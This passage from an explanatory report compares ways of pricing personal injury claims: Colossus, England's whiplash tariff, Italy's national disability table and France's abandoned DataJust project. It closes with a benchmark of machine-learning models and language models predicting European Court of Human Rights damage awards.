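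A claimant might still choose the program. Two thirds of claimants would get more from the single adjuster, but one in ten would get less than $4,200, and someone who has to pay the rent may prefer a certain $8,000. Critics of Colossus rarely acknowledge the benefit of that certainty. A program set at $10,000 would be better still for the same claimant and no harder to build.

Averaging several people's estimates reduces noise without lowering the payments. Kahneman said in an interview that Google gets at least four independent assessments of each job candidate, which at least halves the error. He also said that averaging the estimates of twelve underwriters would eliminate noise and leave only bias, though about 29% of the original noise would remain. No insurer will pay twelve adjusters to assess a $5,000 claim, so software has a practical advantage, but an insurer could afford to have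 four adjusters check a sample of claims.

Unpredictable awards in court can also lower settlements, because claimants have more reason than insurers to avoid the risk of a trial. Half of the mock jurors would have given Boyd nothing, and the other half disagreed greatly about how much to award for his pain. An insurer with thousands of cases can ignore that uncertainty because its wins and losses average out, but Boyd has only one case and would be sensible to accept less than its average value to avoid the risk. A program tuned to past settlements treats these reduced amounts as the value of the injury, so it applies the discount to everyone.

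Some of the variation that software removes is worth keeping. Hans's *What's It Worth?* treats jury awards as imperfect judgments by a community, and a community may reasonably value a lost hobby more highly than an insurer did in its closed claims. Colossus asks about hobbies and everyday activities, so it can distinguish a dancer from a violinist if the medical records mention dancing, but it can't account for anything that lacks a field on the form.

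The 43% also overstates the noise that Colossus can remove, because adjusters can still code the same file differently or steer their entries towards a figure they want. An insurer could measure the remaining noise by giving the same thirty injury files to fifty adjusters, half using the program and half working unaided, and comparing the median relative difference in the two groups. To check whether the program's figures are too high or too low, it could also have a panel of retired judges value the files and compare the averages. If the program narrowed the differences and matched the panel's average, there would be a strong case that it is fairer than unaided adjusters.

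## England's whiplash tariff and Italy's national table

Adjusters are most likely to agree when they all use the same price list. Two such lists now have the force of law in Europe, and both are exact enough for a computer to apply. England and Wales price minor neck and back injuries from car accidents by the number of months they last. Italy prices serious permanent injuries by a disability score and the victim's age.

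### A price by the month

Until 2021, English insurers and lawyers negotiated whiplash payments much as Americans did, but with guidelines from the Judicial College that suggested awards for each kind of injury. A whiplash injury with a nine-month prognosis (a doctor's forecast of how long it will last) was worth about £2,600 on average, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Statutory Review of the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* (2024). Parliament provided for a tariff in the *Civil Liability Act 2018*, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, set the amounts in *The Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021*. From 31 May 2021, the tariff for a nine-month injury was £840, which was 68% less.

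Ministers deliberately set the tariff below what courts used to award. They looked at past settlements and the guidelines when they chose the amounts, but they also wanted to bring down motor insurance premiums.

*The Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025* raised the tariff amounts by 14–15% for accidents on or after 31 May 2025. The last column of the table below shows the new whiplash-only amount divided by the longest duration in its band.

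| Injury lasts up to | 2021 amount | 2025 amount | 2025 amount with minor psychological injury | 2025 amount per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £240 | £275 | £300 | £92 |
| 6 months | £495 | £565 | £595 | £94 |
| 9 months | £840 | £965 | £1,025 | £107 |
| 12 months | £1,320 | £1,510 | £1,595 | £126 |
| 15 months | £2,040 | £2,335 | £2,435 | £156 |
| 18 months | £3,005 | £3,445 | £3,550 | £191 |
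| 24 months | £4,215 | £4,830 | £4,975 | £201 |

If a driver hurt in June 2025 has a stiff neck that a doctor expects to last seven months, and is nervous in cars for a year, the tariff gives £1,025. The neck injury puts the claim in the nine-month row, and the anxiety puts it in the psychological column. The length of the anxiety doesn't affect the award. If the driver was 10% to blame, the award falls to £922.50. A court can add up to 20% in an exceptional case, which would bring the award to at most £1,107 after the deduction for blame.

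The tariff doesn't depend on medical bills or wages, so it avoids the multiplier's odd results. But duration is a crude measure of suffering. Someone who can barely turn their head for three months gets £275, while someone with a mild ache for thirteen months gets £2,335.

The tariff covers sprains, tears and lesser damage to the soft tissue of the neck, back or shoulder, lasting up to two years. It applies only to people in motor vehicles other than motorcycles. If a driver and a motorcyclist sprained their necks in the same collision and both recovered in nine months, the driver would get £965. The motorcyclist would still claim under the old method, which paid about £2,600 on average before the reform.

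Only the Lord Chancellor can change the tariff, so an insurer's low settlements can't reduce it as they can a Colossus curve. Inflation can still erode its value. In 2021 the ministry set the six-to-nine-month band at £840, which was £775 plus £65 for three years of forecast inflation. Prices rose about twice as fast as forecast, and the ministry calculated that the band should have been £915 by May 2024, when claimants were still getting £840. The 2025 amounts include a new allowance for inflation to 2027.

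Claimants' lawyers asked for an annual increase instead. The Lord Chancellor refused, arguing that people would put off settling to catch the next rise. That argument is weak, because the 2025 increase depends on the date of the accident, and an annual one could too, so claimants would gain nothing by waiting to settle. Ireland has also had to consider raising the awards in its own Personal Injuries Guidelines, according to the law firm Kennedys' *Personal Injury Brief* (2025).

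### What one month of prognosis is worth

According to a UK government fact sheet, claimants would be able to look up their compensation using the prognosis in their medical report. The doctor therefore has a strong influence on the award. The report must come from an accredited expert whom the claimant selects through an official portal called MedCo, and insurers and lawyers may not make or invite an offer before they have seen it. If they break this rule, their regulator can act against them, but the settlement still binds the claimant.

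If one doctor forecasts six months of symptoms and another, examining the same neck, forecasts seven, the first report is worth £565 and the second £965. The difference is 52% of the average of the two amounts, which is more than the 43% median gap between claims adjusters in the insurance company's noise audit. Forecasts of twelve and thirteen months give £1,510 and £2,335, a difference of 43% by the same measure. Two forecasts in the same band give the same award, so a banded tariff removes most small disagreements and magnifies the few that fall on either side of a boundary.

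The ministry heard that when a forecast overlaps two bands, claimants argue for the higher one and insurers for the lower. It blamed unclear medical reports and kept the bands. Some respondents also suspected that doctors were giving more thirteen-month prognoses, which would move claims into a higher band. MedCo's figures don't support this. Between 2019/20 and 2023/24, the largest change in any band's share of reports was a rise of three percentage points, in the three-to-six-month band. This is good evidence against widespread gaming, though it can't show whether individual forecasts are right.

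The 20% uplift is the tariff's only allowance for unusual people. The ministry says the cap followed a similar Italian rule. Nobody has defined "exceptional", and the Lord Chancellor declined to do so in 2024, saying that every case is different. An uplift could add at most £113 for a professional dancer with a five-month neck injury, though lost earnings are a separate claim.

### The portal

The government opened a free website, Official Injury Claim, on the day the tariff took effect. The Motor Insurers' Bureau developed it for the ministry so that injured people could use it without a lawyer. At the same time, the small claims track's limit for road accident injuries rose from £1,000 to £5,000. On that track, the winner generally can't recover a lawyer's fees from the loser.

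Since the launch, 89% of claimants have still had professional representation, according to *Whiplash reforms have impacted access to justice* by the Law Society, which represents solicitors. The figures below come from Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026), except the last row, which is the number of uplifts divided by the number of tariff awards.

| | Without a representative | With a representative |
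|---|---|---|
| Claims made, April to June 2026 | 7,184 | 49,628 |
| Average days to settle, June 2026 | 173 | 386 |
| Average tariff award since launch | £750 | £748 |
| Average award for other injuries since launch | £1,079 | £1,073 |
| Asked for an uplift, April to June 2026 | 38.4% | 23.6% |
| Received an uplift, since launch | 4.5% | 1.3% |

Claimants with and without representatives get almost identical awards, as expected under a fixed tariff, so those who pay a representative out of the award probably end up with less. The comparison isn't a fair test, since people with complicated injuries may be more likely to hire someone. Still, a £2 gap after more than 450,000 tariff awards makes it unlikely that a good negotiator can get more out of the tariff itself.

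Claimants often request an uplift but rarely receive one. Fewer than one request in ten appears to succeed, though this estimate is rough because the requests in the table come from a single quarter and the payments from five years of settlements. The average uplift was about £160. Uplifts are capped at 20%, so one of that size is possible only on a tariff award of about £800 or more. People who get an uplift therefore tend to have injuries that last slightly longer than average.

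Represented claims take more than twice as long to settle as unrepresented ones. Some of the delay is sensible, since a claimant can wait to see whether the doctor's prognosis proves right before accepting money. The ministry also found that represented claimants disclose their medical reports much later. Claimants' lawyers blamed insurers, accusing some of offering less than the tariff amount for the prognosis in the report. Because the tariff is public, anyone can check such an offer against it.

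The portal has received 1,324,098 claims since 2021. Of these, 463,254 have settled and closed, and 412,722 have left for some other reason, which leaves about 448,000, or a third, still in the system. More than 70,000 of those are dormant while they wait for a medical report, and have been for 595 days on average. Closing old claims distorts the average settlement time, which rose from around 380 days to 609 in one month when the portal started to clear them out, as Legal Futures' *Average settlement time in whiplash portal shoots up to 609 days* reported.

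A tariff also doesn't settle who caused the crash or whether the crash caused the pain. Between April and June 2026 insurers denied liability on 5,703 claims and disputed the cause of the injury on another 2,074, together about a fifth of their decisions. In the same three months more claims left the portal without a settlement (27,486) than settled in it (24,961). For people without a representative, insurers were responsible for about two thirds of those exits. The reason users most often selected was "complex issues of law", although people were supposed to be able to use the portal on their own.

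### A sore neck and a sore knee

The Act covers whiplash and minor psychological injuries, so a driver who also bruises a knee has injuries valued under two systems. The tariff fixes the amount for the neck, but the knee is valued through the older process, which uses the Judicial College's guidelines and leaves room for argument. In Official Injury Claim's 2026 breakdown, 69.5% of claims included both tariff and non-tariff injuries, and 26.5% included only tariff injuries.

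The difficulty is that both injuries can cause the same bad night's sleep. The UK Supreme Court's *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024) decided the test cases of two men, Rabot and Briggs, who were injured in separate accidents. The defendants wanted to pay the tariff amount plus a sum only for pain that the other injury alone had caused. The claimants wanted the tariff amount plus the full sum for the other injury, with no deduction.

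The court unanimously rejected both. Under the defendants' approach, someone with two injuries could get less than someone with just the knee injury, and claimants would have to work out which injury had caused which part of their pain. Simple addition, the approach a computer would find easiest, would pay twice for the same suffering. Lord Burrows set out these steps for judges:

1. Find the tariff amount for the whiplash.
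2. Assess the other injuries in the ordinary way.
3. Add the two.
4. Step back and consider whether the total pays too much or too little for the pain that the injuries share.
5. Make any adjustment to the second sum, since the tariff amount is fixed.
6. Check that the total is no lower than the other injuries would have earned on their own.

| | Rabot | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff amount | £1,390 | £840 |
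| Other injuries | £2,500 | £3,000 |
| Sum | £3,890 | £3,840 |
| District judge's award | £3,100 | £2,800 |
| Final award | £3,100 | £3,500 |
| Final deduction as a share of the tariff amount | 57% | 40% |

Briggs's first award broke the sixth rule, because his other injuries alone were worth £3,000. The Court of Appeal raised it to £3,500, and the Supreme Court upheld that amount.

Because of the sixth step, the deduction can never exceed the tariff amount, so Rabot's total had to fall between £2,500 and £3,890 unless a judge thought the simple sum was too low. Software can calculate those limits exactly, but choosing a figure between them takes judgment, and the proportions deducted in the two final awards were quite different. An insurer that automated this step would have to learn a typical deduction from past cases, which again raises the questions about whose cases those are.

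Mixed claims seem to be becoming more common. Insurance Times reports one firm's estimate that 37% of claims in 2021 included an injury outside the tariff, and that over 53% did by the middle of 2025. One explanation is that the tariff cut whiplash awards so much that claimants and their lawyers now look for other injuries to add. Another is that claimants always had other injuries, such as sore knees, but had little reason to list them when the neck injury alone brought £2,600. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from claim counts. Either way, the incentive to list other injuries has grown, because the latest edition of the guidelines raised awards for them by about 22%, while the tariff rose by 14–15%.

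Insurers had hoped the judges would take this trend into account. *Supreme Court decision in Mixed Injury test cases* (2024), by Crown Office Chambers, the defendants' barrister's chambers, notes that the court could not consider evidence of a surge in mixed claims and left the matter to Parliament.

Discretion seems to matter most in the part of a mixed claim that has no fixed price. For its 2024 review, the Ministry of Justice compared the portal's averages with 100 court files from Birkenhead, Chelmsford, Manchester and St Helens. The tariff part averaged £662 in court and £747 in the portal. The part for other injuries averaged £1,566 in court, 59% more than the portal's £985. The ministry concluded that people who settle in the portal aren't losing out, because harder and more valuable cases go to court. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same gap would appear if insurers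 made low offers for the other injuries and only the most determined claimants refused them. To separate the two explanations, the ministry could have had a judge value a sample of settled portal claims from their medical reports.

### Where the savings went

The ministry estimated that claims fell by around 45% from before the reform to 2023/24, after allowing for claims that go through a separate system for larger injuries. Claims have kept falling since. Legal Futures' *Motor injury claims and OIC activity fall to new low* reports 282,428 motor injury claims in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before, with the last quarter 65% below the same quarter of 2019. Fewer people may be getting hurt, or fewer may think £565 is worth claiming. The tariff can't be the whole cause, since part of the fall came long after it took effect.

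Ministers had told drivers to expect savings of £35 a year. The Treasury later found a saving of £31 per policyholder over three years, according to Legal Futures' *Treasury*. The Treasury's data, from 30 insurers, run from April 2020 to March 2023, and the tariff existed for only the last 22 of those 36 months. If the whole £31 arose in that time, the saving was about £17 a year, about half what ministers had promised. In Legal Futures' *Whiplash reforms have “utterly failed”, government told*, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers says insurers have saved £2.2 billion on injury claims while premiums have risen by 69%. Premiums also cover repairs and stolen cars, so they could have risen even if insurers had passed on all their savings on injury claims.

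In April 2026 the ministry was still working on a broader review of the reforms and hoped to publish it in the summer, according to minutes of its *Official Injury Claim (OIC) advisory group meeting* (2026).

### Italy's disability points

Italy's system starts from a doctor's rating of the victim's permanent disability, out of 100 points. Italian courts awarded money by the point long before there was a national table for serious injuries, and the court in Milan published the most influential table. Judges there used the points and the person's age to set a standard value for "biological" harm, meaning the loss of physical or mental function. They then added between a quarter and a half for "moral" harm, meaning the suffering itself, and could adjust the result for the individual.

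After rulings by Italy's highest civil court in November 2008, the Milan judges included moral harm in the value of each point. This increased the value by 25% for injuries of up to 9 points, by 26% at 10 points rising to 50% at 34, and by 50% above that. The judges set the increase that high because courts had been awarding close to the old maximum for injuries of 10 points or more. So the Milan table, unlike the English tariff, began partly as a record of what judges were already doing.

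Other courts had their own tables. For a 10-point injury, the Tribunale di Roma (2025) lists an addition for moral harm of 5.155% to 20%, with an average of 12.5%, compared with Milan's 26%. The percentages alone don't show which court awarded more, since that also depends on the value each put on the physical harm. But two people with the same injury could have their damages calculated differently because they lived in different cities, much as Allstate's claimants could under its 119 tuning regions.

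A 2005 law called for a single national table in Italy. The government issued the decree creating it twenty years later, in January 2025, and it took effect on 5 March, according to the reinsurer Gen Re (2025). The table covers injuries of 10 points and above from motor vehicle and boat accidents and from medical treatment, according to the text that the motoring club ACI reproduces. An older table covers injuries of 1 to 9 points. *Proposta di una tabella unica nazionale per il risarcimento del danno* (2021), a paper from the insurance supervisor IVASS, calls the underlying method the "variable point" system because the value of a point changes with the severity of the injury.

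### One claimant with 20 points

The calculation has this form:

*award = base value × severity multiplier × points × age coefficient × (1 + moral harm) × (1 + personal adjustment)*

A person with 20 points receives more than twice as much as a person of the same age with 10, because each point is worth more at higher severity. The age coefficient lowers the award for older people, because they will on average live with the disability for fewer years.

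In this example, a 40-year-old has a permanently damaged leg rated at 20 points. The table uses the 2025 decree's multiplier for 20 points and the base value from a 2021 draft. Moral harm is set at Milan's percentage for 20 points, and the last two inputs are assumptions. Officials have raised Italian injury amounts since 2021, so a real award would be higher, but the example shows how much each step changes the result.

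| Step | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value of a point | €814.27 | €814 |
| Severity multiplier at 20 points | × 4.18 | €3,404 |
| Number of points | × 20 | €68,073 |
| Age coefficient (assumed) | × 0.85 | €57,862 |
| Moral harm | + 36% | €78,692 |
| Personal adjustment (assumed) | + 10% | €86,562 |

A computer can do every line of this and give the same answer every time, but three of the inputs are human judgments. A doctor decides whether the leg is worth 20 points or 21, and one extra point adds more than 5% because the multiplier rises too. When Milan judges chose the moral harm themselves, setting it at a quarter would have given this claimant €72,328 before any personal adjustment, and a half would have given €86,793. The personal adjustment is the Italian counterpart of the English uplift, but it can add more because it applies to a much larger sum. The assumed 10%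 is worth €7,869 here, while the English cap of 20% on the longest tariff injury comes to £966.

England's tariff has steeper steps than Italy's table. In England, lengthening a whiplash forecast from six months to seven raises the award by 71%, while a change of one disability point in 20 moves the Italian award by a small fraction of that. Italian doctors can still disagree by several points, but the award changes in proportion to their disagreement.

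### The height of the curve

Most of the Italian dispute is about the multiplier, which serves the same purpose as Colossus's price curve, except that Italians can look it up and argue about it in public.

Bona (2025), a lawyer who calls the new curve unconstitutional, starts from the older table for minor injuries, in which the multiplier climbs faster at higher scores. Bona assumes that it would keep speeding up past 9 points, beginning with a rise of 0.30 at the tenth, which would make the multiplier at 20 points 6.30 instead of 4.18. The claimant with the damaged leg would then receive €130,464 instead of €86,562, a difference larger than the amount the parties could plausibly dispute over moral harm and personal adjustment combined. The comparison's weakness is that the older table was written for injuries of up to 9 points, and there's no obvious reason why a scale for sprains and small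 fractures should determine compensation for a serious disability.

The consumer group Assoutenti (2021) instead compared the draft with court practice, which is a fairer test. It objected that the draft took its base value from the minor-injury table, although Parliament had told the government to take account of the criteria the courts considered fair, meaning the Milan tables. It estimated in a first rough calculation that insurers would save money on injuries up to at least 90 points. It also predicted that insurers would mostly offer the draft's minimum values, which were lower than Milan's. That prediction is plausible, since an insurer choosing from a published range has the same reason to start at the bottom as one using a Colossus range.

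The calculation was rough and concerned a draft, so it can't establish what the final table did to payments. In 2024 the Council of State, which advises on draft regulations, described the law's purpose quite differently. It said one aim was to prevent valuations that push awards down, according to *TUN* (Spera, 2025), a lecture by a judge who coordinates the Milan court's working group on personal injury. Both accounts could be right if the table sets a minimum that is lower than awards used to be in Milan.

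An early legal dispute concerned accidents that happened before the table existed. In July 2025 the Milan court was hearing an injured worker's claim over an accident that happened before 5 March 2025. It asked Italy's highest civil court whether to value the injury with the new national table or under earlier case law (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). The choice could change the award by far more than any disagreement between doctors. England avoided the problem by printing both the old and new tariffs in its 2025 regulations, with the accident date that determines which one applies.

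## France's DataJust and the prediction of court awards

Italian officials wrote their national table themselves, but the French justice ministry tried to derive one from court judgments with an algorithm called DataJust. It abandoned the project within two years.

The project grew out of a draft reform of civil liability law that the ministry published in March 2017. Officials wanted people with similar injuries to receive similar compensation. Among other tools, they considered an official scale of suggested amounts that victims, insurers, lawyers and judges could consult for free. French legal professionals already used unofficial scales in court and in settlement talks.

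*Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020) gave the minister two years to process personal data from judgments and develop the algorithm. Officials wanted to use it to study liability policy, draw up the scale, inform judges, and show victims and insurers roughly what a claim was worth so that they could settle. In answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the ministry said the scale would cover harms such as pain and disfigurement.

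### From judgments to data

The DataJust team used appeal rulings on personal injury from 2017 to 2019, from both the civil and the administrative courts. According to *DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the ministry's civil law department, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, the team first dropped types of case that have their own compensation rules, such as asbestos. Scripts then cleaned up the text and picked out likely facts, and six legally trained annotators corrected the results by hand. A data scientist used the corrected rulings to train a model to automate more of the extraction.

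The team wanted the following from each ruling:

- the court, the date and the stage of the case
- details of the victim, the cause of the injury and its lasting effects
- each kind of harm, matched to the Dintilhac nomenclature, the standard French list of harms that courts compensate
- the sum the victim asked for, the sum the other side offered, the sum the judge awarded, and the judge's reasons

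The sum a French court awards can be lower than the value it puts on the victim's pain. Suppose a court values the pain at €10,000. If the victim was 20% to blame, the court awards €8,000. If a doctor's mistake cost the patient a 30% chance of recovery, the award is €3,000, because French courts compensate only the lost chance. A program that treats these reduced sums as the price of the pain will set its scale too low, so the team entered the full value by hand. When Allstate tuned Colossus, it instead excluded claimants who were partly to blame, which is simpler but wastes data.

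Other rulings lacked the victim's date of birth, the date the injury had stabilized, or the medical rating for a particular harm. Some judges had also compensated harms not on the Dintilhac list, such as the distress of a patient whom nobody had warned about a risk.

The department concluded that the work still needed a lot of human supervision and that nobody could guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques of the time. There were too many facts to extract from each ruling and too few rulings. If a hypothetical 10,000 usable rulings were sorted by ten age bands, seven levels of pain and ten types of injury, there would be 700 groups of about 14 rulings each. Adding two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the victim had an earlier condition and whether they could still work, would leave three or four rulings per group, so one unusual award could greatly change the suggested amount.

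### The objections

The decree came out during France's first Covid lockdown, which made lawyers suspicious. The ministry replied that the timing had depended only on when the Conseil d'État, which reviews draft decrees and is also the highest administrative court, had examined the text. Sophie Ferry of the national bar council told the press, "We are not opposed in principle to this project", but objected that the ministry had not involved lawyers or offered any guarantees for people's rights.

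The main legal objection concerned full reparation, the principle that a victim should recover exactly what they lost. In the parliamentary question *Décret « DataJust » du 27 mars 2020*, O'Petit relayed lawyers' worry that a scale built from past rulings might breach it. The ministry's defence, printed in the Sénat's *Publication du décret n° 2020-356 portant création du traitement DataJust* (2020), was that compensation would remain full and individual and judges would remain independent. The disagreement is about how people would use the scale. An average of past awards is only information if judges feel free to depart from it, but it is much closer to a tariff if judges and insurers treat it as the normal amount. Neither side could settle that question, because the ministry could only call the scale "indicative" and the unofficial scales had the same effect with less scrutiny.

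The law firm Soulier Avocats (2020) also argued that steering people away from court would leave them alone with the insurer in an unbalanced negotiation. The negotiation is unbalanced, but many injured people settle without a judge anyway, and a free official scale would have given them information that insurers already have. The objection is stronger if the published amounts are too low, because the insurer could then cite an official figure to justify a low offer.

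Jami-Caston (2020) reports in *Datajust ou la loi de l'algorithme ?* that France's data protection authority warned about discriminatory bias. If courts had undervalued some people's injuries, a scale based on past awards would do the same, even with the victims' names removed.

### A win in court and an early end

La Quadrature du Net (2021), an association that defends civil liberties online, asked the Conseil d'État to strike down the DataJust decree. Judgments in injury cases contain a great deal of private information, including medical experts' opinions and details of people's finances, working lives and criminal convictions. In *Mémoire en réplique*, the association's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021), accused the ministry of being evasive about which data it needed. The ministry had filed its defence only on 7 December 2021.

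On 30 December the Conseil d'État upheld the decree, according to the trade site ActuIA. The site also reported, citing the magazine Acteurs Publics, that the ministry decided on 13 January 2022 to abandon DataJust, though the ministry had not confirmed this at the time. The reported reasons were the complexity of the task and the resources needed to study and prevent bias. DataJust's data left out first-instance judgments. People appeal when they are unhappy with an award and the sum justifies the cost, so appeal rulings are probably an unrepresentative sample, much as jury verdicts are in the United States.

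In its later presentation, the ministry also blamed the difficulty of the cases and the small number of rulings, which supports the technical explanation. But the team also had little more than two months left, because its two-year permission ran out at the end of March. Hetzel (2022), an opposition deputy, asked why the project had ended, how much it had cost, and whether the ministry meant to keep data that the decree required it to delete. The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended on 21 June 2022, the day of the ministry's presentation.

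### What came after DataJust

Private companies sell tools that do part of what DataJust would have done. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, compared two from legal publishers. JurisData Analytics, from LexisNexis, let lawyers search appeal rulings by detailed criteria and estimated the likely compensation from rulings annotated by hand. LegalMetrics, from Lexbase, annotated rulings automatically and sorted them by theme. Such tools give averages, medians and ranges. Other tools use mathematical models of past decisions, which their makers call virtual judges, to produce a spread of possible outcomes for one case.

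These products change quickly. By the time Hyde and colleagues published, Lexbase had withdrawn LegalMetrics, and LexisNexis planned to replace JurisData Analytics with a generative AI product. Hyde and colleagues also note that such companies operate with little regulation, although most French legal professions have strict rules.

The Ministry of Justice has lost interest in predicting awards. *Digitalising Justice* (Dartigue, Durand-Jamis and Sontag-Koenig, 2025), a study for the EU's fundamental rights agency, found in May 2025 that the ministry would rather write a charter for private tools than build its own. A working group then proposed a general AI assistant to help judges and staff with research, summaries and drafting. The minister received the group's report, *L'IA au service de la justice* (Ministère de la Justice), on 23 June (Ministère de la Justice, *Remise du rapport sur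 « L'intelligence artificielle (IA) au service de la justice »*, 2025). The report describes predictive justice as a hackneyed subject and advises the ministry to stay out of it, except to show its limits and fight its harmful effects. Its ten proposals do not include a compensation scale.

### How a model learns from past awards

DataJust mainly described past awards. Petitprez and Bigot, in *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l'évaluation du dommage corporel ?*, describe similar algorithms that use old rulings to calculate a range of awards for each kind of harm. Predicting the award in a new case goes a step further and is easier to test, because a researcher can hide some awards from the program and compare its predictions with the actual awards.

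The simplest way to predict awards is to guess the same amount for every case, whatever its facts. Suppose a court has awarded €0, €2,000, €3,000, €5,000 and €40,000 in five cases. Guessing the average, €10,000, gives a mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual amounts) of €12,000. Guessing the median, €3,000, gives €8,600, and the median is always the best single guess by this measure. A program that uses the facts of each case is useful only if its error is lower than the median's.

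Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for data in rows and columns, start with the same prediction for every case. The program looks for a question that separates the cases it guessed too low from those it guessed too high, such as "was the person detained for more than a year?", and adjusts the predictions on each side by a small amount. It repeats this hundreds of times, each time looking for a question that explains the remaining errors. To avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, researchers measure the errors on a separate set of cases and stop when those errors no longer fall.

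Other programs find the most similar past cases and take the median award, much as a lawyer would. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model on thousands of past cases, adjusting its internal weights so that it learns from the awards. Or they can describe a case in a prompt and ask the model for a number, without training it on awards.

### A test on human rights judgments

In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues compared all these methods on awards from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court hears complaints that a country has violated someone's rights, and it can order the country to pay for suffering, humiliation and similar harm, which it calls non-pecuniary damage. Like a Californian jury, the court has no formula and need not give detailed reasons for the figure it chooses.

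The researchers collected 18,367 judgments in English and kept 14,575. They removed 2,285 because the court had found no violation and 1,030 because they could not recover the award or separate it from other sums, such as legal costs. They removed the other few hundred because the judgments gave no clear reason for awarding nothing or used currencies from before the euro.

The benchmark, ECtHR-NPD, depends on hiding the award from the programs it tests. A judgment is written after the court has decided, so its text contains the award and many hints about it. The programs received the facts of the case, the rights violated, the country, the year, and the country's GDP, but not the sum the applicant had claimed, the government's response to it, the court's reasoning about compensation, or the final order. Some programs also received a short coded version of the facts, such as "Armenia, 2020,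 one adult man, unlawful detention, 18 months."

The researchers split the cases by date. They trained the programs on 10,217 judgments up to July 2019, tuned them on the next 1,461, and tested them on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. An insurer would have to use such a program the same way, predicting new awards from old ones. A random split would have made the test easier, because the court decides many near-identical cases, and a program could have learned the answer to one from another.

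The table shows a selection of the results. "Typical error" is the median, so half of the predictions were closer than that.

| Program | How it reaches a figure | Mean absolute error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Gradient-boosted trees on coded facts | €9,881 | €2,315 |
| ModernBERT with coded facts | Fine-tuned language model | €10,074 | €2,999 |
| BGE-M3 (dense) | Median of similar past cases | €10,177 | €3,150 |
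| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompt, reasoning step by step | €10,782 | €4,500 |
| Same guess for everyone | Median of the training cases | €11,006 | €3,200 |
| Zero for everyone | None | €11,713 | €3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt, reasoning step by step | €16,266 | €5,000 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 agent | Looks up law and past cases | €16,571 | €5,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt, direct answer | €25,438 | €4,800 |

CatBoost performed best, but its mean absolute error was only €1,125 (10.2%) lower than that of the constant guess. On typical cases, its error was 28% lower. Its lead over the next two programs in the table was too small to be statistically reliable.

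In their main comparison, Pu and colleagues report sixteen results for prompted language models and agents. Only one beat the constant guess, and fourteen were worse than predicting zero for everyone. Bigger models weren't reliably more accurate. With step-by-step prompts, the smallest Qwen model had little more than half the error of the largest.

Four language models were given up to five similar judgments, including the awards and reasoning, and three of them made larger errors than with step-by-step prompts alone. GPT-5.4's error rose from €16,266 to €22,051. Taking the median award from similar cases was more accurate than any of the four models. In Saks's experiment, mock jurors' awards had varied less when they saw past awards.

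Replacing the full facts with the shorter, coded version lowered the prompted models' error in six of the eight comparisons, though it raised the error of the smallest Qwen model when that model reasoned step by step. Colossus's designers made a similar choice when they had adjusters fill in a form, and it seems to help these models too. Even with the coded facts, though, no prompted model did better than the constant guess.

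### Zero awards, large awards and many applicants

Pu and colleagues found three main failures. The first row of the table below covers the roughly one-third of test cases in which the court found a violation but awarded nothing for non-pecuniary damage. All the case counts except the 118 are calculated from the averages and percentages they report.

| Award | Cases | CatBoost's average error | Qwen3.5-9B's average error | MiniMax agent's average error |
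|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 953 | €3,089 | €6,597 | €21,977 |
| Up to €10,000 | about 1,333 | €2,401 | €3,713 | €6,345 |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | about 493 | €15,486 | €13,404 | €13,121 |
| Over €50,000 | 118 | €125,816 | €113,482 | €102,854 |

The court may award nothing even to someone who suffered greatly. It may say that its finding of a violation is satisfaction enough, or that a national court has already compensated the applicant. The applicant may have asked for nothing, filed the claim late, failed to support it, or died with no relative to continue the case. Most of these reasons appear only in the part of the judgment that the researchers withheld from the program, which leaves it little basis for predicting these zeros.

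The programs were poor at spotting awards of zero. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed zeros and false alarms, CatBoost scored 0.190 and GPT-5.4 scored at most 0.035. Predicting zero for everyone scores 0.495. Only some of the programs that look up similar cases beat that, and the best of them reached 0.530.

At the other extreme, the 118 awards above €50,000 make up 4.1% of the test set but account for about 52% of CatBoost's total error. Without them, its mean absolute error would fall from €9,881 to about €5,000. Most of these errors are presumably underestimates, because there are few large awards to learn from and a program trained to minimize average error does well by predicting amounts close to the common small awards. An insurer that used such predictions would price most small claims roughly right but offer far too little to the people with the worst injuries, and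 the average error would hardly show it.

Language models also have difficulty with the size of awards because they learn to predict numbers as pieces of text. Ordinary training does not treat an error of €500,000 as a hundred times worse than an error of €5,000. Pu and colleagues suggest training methods that penalize numerical distance, or a two-step model that first predicts whether there will be an award and then its size. They concede that the two-step model would struggle here because the reasons for zero awards are hidden.

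The last failure looks like a mistake in legal reasoning. Some judgments cover dozens of people, and Qwen3.5-Plus sometimes set an amount per person and multiplied it by the number of applicants. In a case with 90 applicants, it predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each, and the court awarded €12,500 in total. In another with 195 applicants, it predicted €1,500,000 and the court awarded €7,500. Those two predictions would add about €670 to the average error over all 2,897 cases, which is more than half of CatBoost's advantage over the constant guess.

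Multiplying by the number of applicants makes some sense, since each person has suffered separately, but the court often sets one sum for the whole case without saying how it is divided. Adding a whiplash tariff to the award for a sore knee raises the same problem, and the UK Supreme Court told English judges to check the total when they do so. Even so, €7,500 among 195 people is about €38 each, which is suspiciously little. Some of them may have received nothing for procedural reasons, or the recorded total may be wrong. Pu and colleagues accept that errors may remain in their data, particularly in cases with many applicants.

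### When the agents could see the claims

In a separate run, the researchers gave two agents the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning about compensation, which they had otherwise withheld. The Qwen3.5-Plus agent's error fell from €18,220 to €8,810 and the MiniMax agent's from €16,571 to €8,819. Both became nearly perfect at identifying zero awards.

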